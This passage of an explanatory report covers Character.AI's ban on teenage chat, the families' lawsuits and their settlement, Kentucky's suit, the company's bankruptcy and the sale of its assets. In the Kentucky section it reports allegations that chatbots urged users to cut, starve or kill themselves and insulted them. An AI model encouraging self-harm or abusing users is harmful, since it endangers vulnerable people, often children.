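The ban also carried a risk for the teenagers most attached to their Characters. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at Berkeley, supported it but warned that some children might feel as if a best friend had died. She asked California's health department to issue a public warning to parents, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. Cassie Lawrence, a Character.AI spokesperson, replied that the company was phasing in the ban gradually, had consulted experts in teenage online safety, and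 had given users lists of mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, wanted a slower withdrawal and active help finding clinicians. Less than four weeks was a short time for a teenager who had confided in a Character every day, and many parents did not know their child used the app.

### The ban and the free-speech defence

The ban may seem to contradict the company's defence in court. In January 2025 its lawyers argued that users had a First Amendment right to receive the Characters' output, and nine months later the company cut off some of those users.

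The two positions are legally compatible because the First Amendment restricts the government, including courts that award damages, and leaves companies free to choose their audience. A bookshop can stop selling a novel and still object if the state bans it. Kathleen Farley, a lawyer for the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that voluntary limits are the kind of decision the First Amendment encourages, and compared them to the film industry's age ratings.

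Anand's support for Hawley's bill is harder to reconcile with the defence. He told TIME that he welcomed it and that safety for under-18s "has to be regulated". A federal ban would be government action, and minors have free-speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, which Conway discussed, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. If Characters' replies are protected speech, a law that keeps teenagers from receiving them would face a similar challenge. Anand's view of the bill did not bind his lawyers in Garcia's case, but they would have found it awkward to defend teenagers' right to chat while their client endorsed a law against it.

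In the announcement, the company also repeated regulators' concern that chat might affect teenagers even with perfect content controls. It thereby acknowledged that the format could be a problem apart from anything a Character wrote, a distinction the families' lawyers could use. Conway had similarly allowed Garcia's product claims because they concerned the app's design rather than its ideas.

### Why he said little, and what the ban could prove

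A chief executive in Anand's position has good reasons to avoid discussing a pending case, so declining to comment doesn't indicate whether the company is at fault. Under the federal rules of evidence, what executives say about their company's business while employed there counts as the company's own statement, so the other side can put it before a jury. Lawyers can also question the executive about it under oath. An executive who explains a decision by describing legal advice may lose the right to keep that advice confidential.

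Anand's explanations for the ban were also legally safer than admitting that chat had harmed children. Saying that nobody knows whether long chats are good or bad does not concede a defect or admit causing an injury. The families could still have argued that a company unsure of its product's effects on children should have warned parents.

The ban would have been little use to the families as evidence because of Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which also limited the Texas families' argument about the suicide-prevention pop-up. The rule bars plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect, or the need for a warning. Without it, companies might delay safety improvements for fear that a jury would treat them as admissions of fault. All the injuries in the family suits came before October 2025, so Garcia could not have told a jury that the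 ban proved the app was unsafe for her son.

If Character.AI had claimed at trial that it could not have kept minors out of open-ended chat, the families could have cited the ban as evidence that it could. The company could have avoided this by conceding that it had been able to keep them out. The families could also have tried to use the ban to contradict a witness who testified that the app had been as safe as possible for teenagers, but courts keep this exception narrow so that it does not defeat the rule.

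The rule limits what a jury hears but does not limit what lawyers can demand from the other side before trial. Many courts also apply it only to the safety measure itself, not to a company's earlier analysis of the problem. The families could therefore have sought internal documents about why Character.AI ended chat for teenagers, and these might have been more useful to them than the ban. The rule would also not protect the company against a claim by a teenager who got past the age checks and was harmed after the ban, because it covers only measures taken after the injury.

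### His last months and the move to Disney

Anand gave themediabrain a long interview in the first half of 2026, published as *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*. He described Character.AI as an entertainment company, a cross between Roblox, TikTok and the story-sharing site Wattpad. He again backed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and argued that Apple's and Google's app stores should be the first to check ages. That would spare each app from running its own checks, but it would also move much of the responsibility from Character.AI to Apple and Google.

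Anand described the 2024 deal with Google as "purely a backward-looking" technology licence that had nothing to do with the app. This did not address Garcia's main theory against Google, which concerned the technology and computing power Google had allegedly provided before the deal. The interviewer also asked about a new suit in which Pennsylvania accused the company's chatbots of practising medicine unlawfully. The company later said in a statement that it did not comment on pending litigation, but it defended the disclaimers in every chat that users should treat what Characters say as fiction.

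Disney announced on 18 September 2026 that it had hired Anand as its first company-wide chief technology officer, starting on 2 October. A year earlier, Disney had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter over unauthorised Disney characters, and the startup had removed them, according to The Straits Times' *Disney taps AI executive Karandeep Anand as first tech chief* (2026). Disney had also warned that the chatbots could damage its brands, Lang wrote in *Disney Appoints AI Evangelist Karandeep Anand As CTO* (2026). Lang also mentioned the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and injuries, which Character.AI had settled by then.

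In his statement on the appointment, quoted in *Disney names former Character.AI CEO Karandeep Anand as chief technology officer* (Sunil, 2026), Anand described his lifelong admiration for Disney and its storytelling but did not mention the lawsuits or teenage safety. In its announcement, *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026), Character.AI described itself as "leading the industry in AI safety" and said that some of its technical staff would probably follow him. It told users that the app was "still live and online" but did not name a successor. Less than four weeks later, the company was in bankruptcy and Disney was preparing a $20 million bid for its assets (Knapp, 2026, *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets*).

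## The settlements, the company's bankruptcy and the state actions

Garcia's case ended less than eight months after Conway let it go forward. On 7 January 2026, the parties told the Florida court that they had agreed to settle in principle but still had to complete the terms. Conway dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

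Google and Character Technologies reached similar agreements with the other families that week. The ABA Journal lists settlements in Colorado, New York and Texas, so with Garcia's, the settlements covered all five suits.

The Texas case had reportedly moved to arbitration by then. J.F.'s mother, testifying as Jane Doe at the September 2025 Senate hearing, said Character Technologies had forced her into arbitration by relying on terms her son had accepted at 15. In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury, the hearing is closed, and the losing side has little chance of appeal. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, so the family had grounds to dispute the company's argument, but the settlement made that unnecessary.

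### What the parties disclosed

Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the court filings contain no admission of liability and that the parties did not disclose the terms. The public therefore does not know how much the families received or how much of it Google paid. Google's participation doesn't show that it accepted Garcia's account of its role, because a defendant with a good case may still settle to avoid the cost of a trial, the release of internal documents or the risk of a large verdict.

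The agreements took months to complete. On 31 July 2026, the parties in Colorado told the court they had signed settlements and were "awaiting necessary judicial approvals of a minor settlement", according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). A "minor settlement" is one made on behalf of a child. Parents often need a judge's permission to give up a child's legal claims because the child cannot consent and the parents' interests may differ from the child's.

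### What the settlements left undecided

No jury heard evidence about whether Character.AI caused any child's death or injury, and the company never had to defend its design choices at trial. Most of the internal documents the two sides might have disputed never became public.

The settlements left Conway's May 2025 ruling as the only substantive decision in the family cases. Other judges can cite it but do not have to follow it, because it came from a trial court, and Conway had decided only that Garcia's allegations were plausible. She had refused to allow an early appeal on whether chatbot replies are speech, and the settlements ended the chance of an appeal after trial. As a result, no higher court ruled on that question or on her treatment of the app as a product.

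Google's liability also remained undecided. Conway had accepted Garcia's theories that Google supplied a component of the app and knowingly assisted its maker, but nobody tested them against evidence. Federal evidence rules generally bar later plaintiffs from using the settlement to prove that Google was liable.

### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas on 8 January 2026, the day after the Garcia parties announced their agreement. The families' settlements did not bind the state. He filed in Franklin Circuit Court, a state court, and did not name Google as a defendant. He brought five counts and asked for $2,000 per wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026).

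Kentucky Attorney General Coleman alleged that the company promoted the app as suitable for children even though it exposed them to manipulation and to sexual and self-harm content. He also accused the company of gathering children's data without asking their parents. In his complaint, he wrote that some Characters imitated figures from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and he quoted a cease-and-desist letter in which Disney called some of the chatbots "sexually exploitive" and dangerous to children.

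Garcia needed to show that the app caused her son's death, but a state that seeks penalties for misleading consumers can generally succeed by proving the deception, without showing that it caused a particular injury.

Coleman filed an unredacted complaint on 7 October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges Characters sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves. In one exchange, a Character insulted a user who was unhappy about their appearance and urged them to starve. In another, a Character encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. A third user complained to the company's help centre in March 2025 about a Character's abusive messages.

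These conversations reportedly took place in 2025, after Character.AI had announced its suicide-prevention pop-up and its separate model for teenagers. If the logs are accurate, those measures did not prevent some of the conduct they were meant to stop. But the complaint does not give every user's age and alleges only that at least some were children. A handful of exchanges also cannot show how often this happened on an app with more than 20 million monthly users.

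A Google spokesperson responded that Google had not taken part in developing Character.AI's products, according to the Chinese news site DoNews, which relayed the Reuters report. Google gave the same defence in the Garcia case.

The company has since added safety measures, and Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the alleged behaviour. That test is mildly reassuring about the app in October 2026 but is weak evidence of how it behaved in 2025. Character.AI's new chief executive, Colin Adams, later said that community safety "has remained a priority" throughout the company's sale. His statement did not address Kentucky's allegations.

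### Why the company went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, five days after Kentucky's unredacted filing. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

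Adams, who had succeeded Anand, wrote in a declaration to the court that the technology was expensive to operate and that the company had always "struggled with profitability." Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays his figures from the technology news site 404 Media. The monthly averages for 2026 below are his eight-month totals divided by eight.

| Item | Amount per month |
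|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | $2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources at its peak | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

In its best month, Character.AI earned less than it was spending each month on computing alone in 2026. Computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month, so the company would have lost more than $4 million a month even with peak revenue and no legal bills.

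The figures also give a rough ceiling for the company's regular legal costs. Revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month and losses were at most $9 million, so total spending was probably no more than about $14.3 million. Subtracting computing and staff leaves at most $4.8 million for everything else, including marketing and rent, so the legal bill may have been much smaller. This estimate compares August's loss with average costs over eight months, and it could miss a one-off settlement payment that the company recorded separately.

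The company had tried to reduce its losses. It moved to cheaper chips, adapted openly available models instead of developing its own, and cut staff. These steps lowered computing costs by about half from their 2024 level. It also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. But many employees left because they doubted the company would survive.

*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports the company's view that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The figures support that view. Koebler also treats the case as an early sign of an AI bubble collapsing, which is harder to establish from one company with a largely free entertainment app.

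The lawsuits may still have hurt the company beyond its legal costs by discouraging investors. Larger AI companies also spend heavily, but they can raise more money or use profits from other businesses. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. By 2026, anyone considering a new investment had to weigh the state investigations, the possibility of more suits and the loss of teenage chat users. The declaration's figures do not show how much these problems discouraged investors.

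Bankruptcy could also have affected the families if the company had not yet paid its share of the settlements. People with unpaid settlements are usually treated as unsecured creditors, and a bankrupt company can sometimes recover payments it made in the 90 days before filing. Google's involvement may therefore have helped the families regardless of how strong their claims against it were, because Google could afford to pay.

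Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private suits against a company, but it generally lets states continue to enforce consumer-protection laws. Kentucky could therefore still seek a judgment and an order changing the company's conduct, although it would have to go through the bankruptcy court to collect money from the company. The founders did not join the company's bankruptcy filing, so it does not automatically protect them.

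### The states' conditions for a sale

On 14 October, two days after the bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a bipartisan group that wanted protections for children and consumers in any sale. The notice reserved the states' right to object later, but was not itself a lawsuit or a formal objection.

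Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued. They tried to negotiate safety and privacy terms with the company but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Kentucky was the only state whose attorney general had sued. Pennsylvania's medical board had taken separate action on 1 May over a Character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

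The states wanted a buyer to check ages by more than self-declared birthdates, restrict minors' open-ended chats, and remove Characters that claimed to be therapists, doctors or lawyers. They also asked for crisis safeguards, limits on using conversations to train AI models, and a chance for users to delete their data before a sale.

They objected to the company's existing ban on teenage chat mainly because it was voluntary, so a new owner could reverse it. They added that it covered only users whom the company correctly identified as minors and did not cover the Stories feature. A reversal was a real possibility, since Anand had said in 2025 that he hoped to bring teenage chat back once the technology improved.

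The states also argued that removing names from the user data would not necessarily make the conversations anonymous, because users may have described their jobs, homes and locations in them. Kentucky's complaint cites company records showing more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18.

### The auction

Disney made the opening bid for part of Character Technologies' assets, offering $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The bid agreement was dated 13 October, but the two companies already had a transition services agreement dated 18 September, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney also announced Anand's appointment on 18 September.

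Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the opening bid for the platform, offering $10 million in cash and agreeing to take on some liabilities. Character Technologies selected the bidder on 14 November, a day after the bidder was incorporated, and asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential. The proposed terms did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or limit how it could use or pass on the data, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

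On 24 November, a coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) warned that the sale would transfer private chats "with no safeguards for consumers". The coalition wanted the court to reject the proposed terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale.

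California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the company had promised users that it would not sell their data. Bot Mutiny disputes this, reporting that Character.AI's privacy policy made no promise not to transfer the data. Such a promise would trigger a special safeguard in bankruptcy law. But the states also based their objection on consumer-protection and chatbot laws.

Character Technologies announced the auction results on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform, brand, apps and AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won its licence and "certain Company claims" for $20 million. These claims are the company's own rights to sue others, not the families' claims against it.

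*Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gives details missing from the announcement. The winning platform bid included $24.7 million in cash, and the buyer belongs to a fund managed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Disney's licence covers training and safety code but not user data or finished models. On these figures, the two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's reported debt, though the platform buyer may take on some of it.

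The company said the sale would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or data. This meets one of the states' main demands, but only for users the company has identified as minors. The states had argued that weak age checks between 2022 and 2025 probably led it to classify many minors as adults, and those users' conversations could still go to the buyer. The company said it was transferring adults' data so that they could keep their accounts and chat histories, and that Smirks and Pangs would continue to run the platform.

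As of 6 December 2026, the bankruptcy court had not approved either sale. It had set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both deals around 31 December. Character Technologies had asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, which usually means a buyer does not inherit the seller's past liabilities. The new owner would still have to follow state law when running the app. If the sale to Smirks and Pangs falls through, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.
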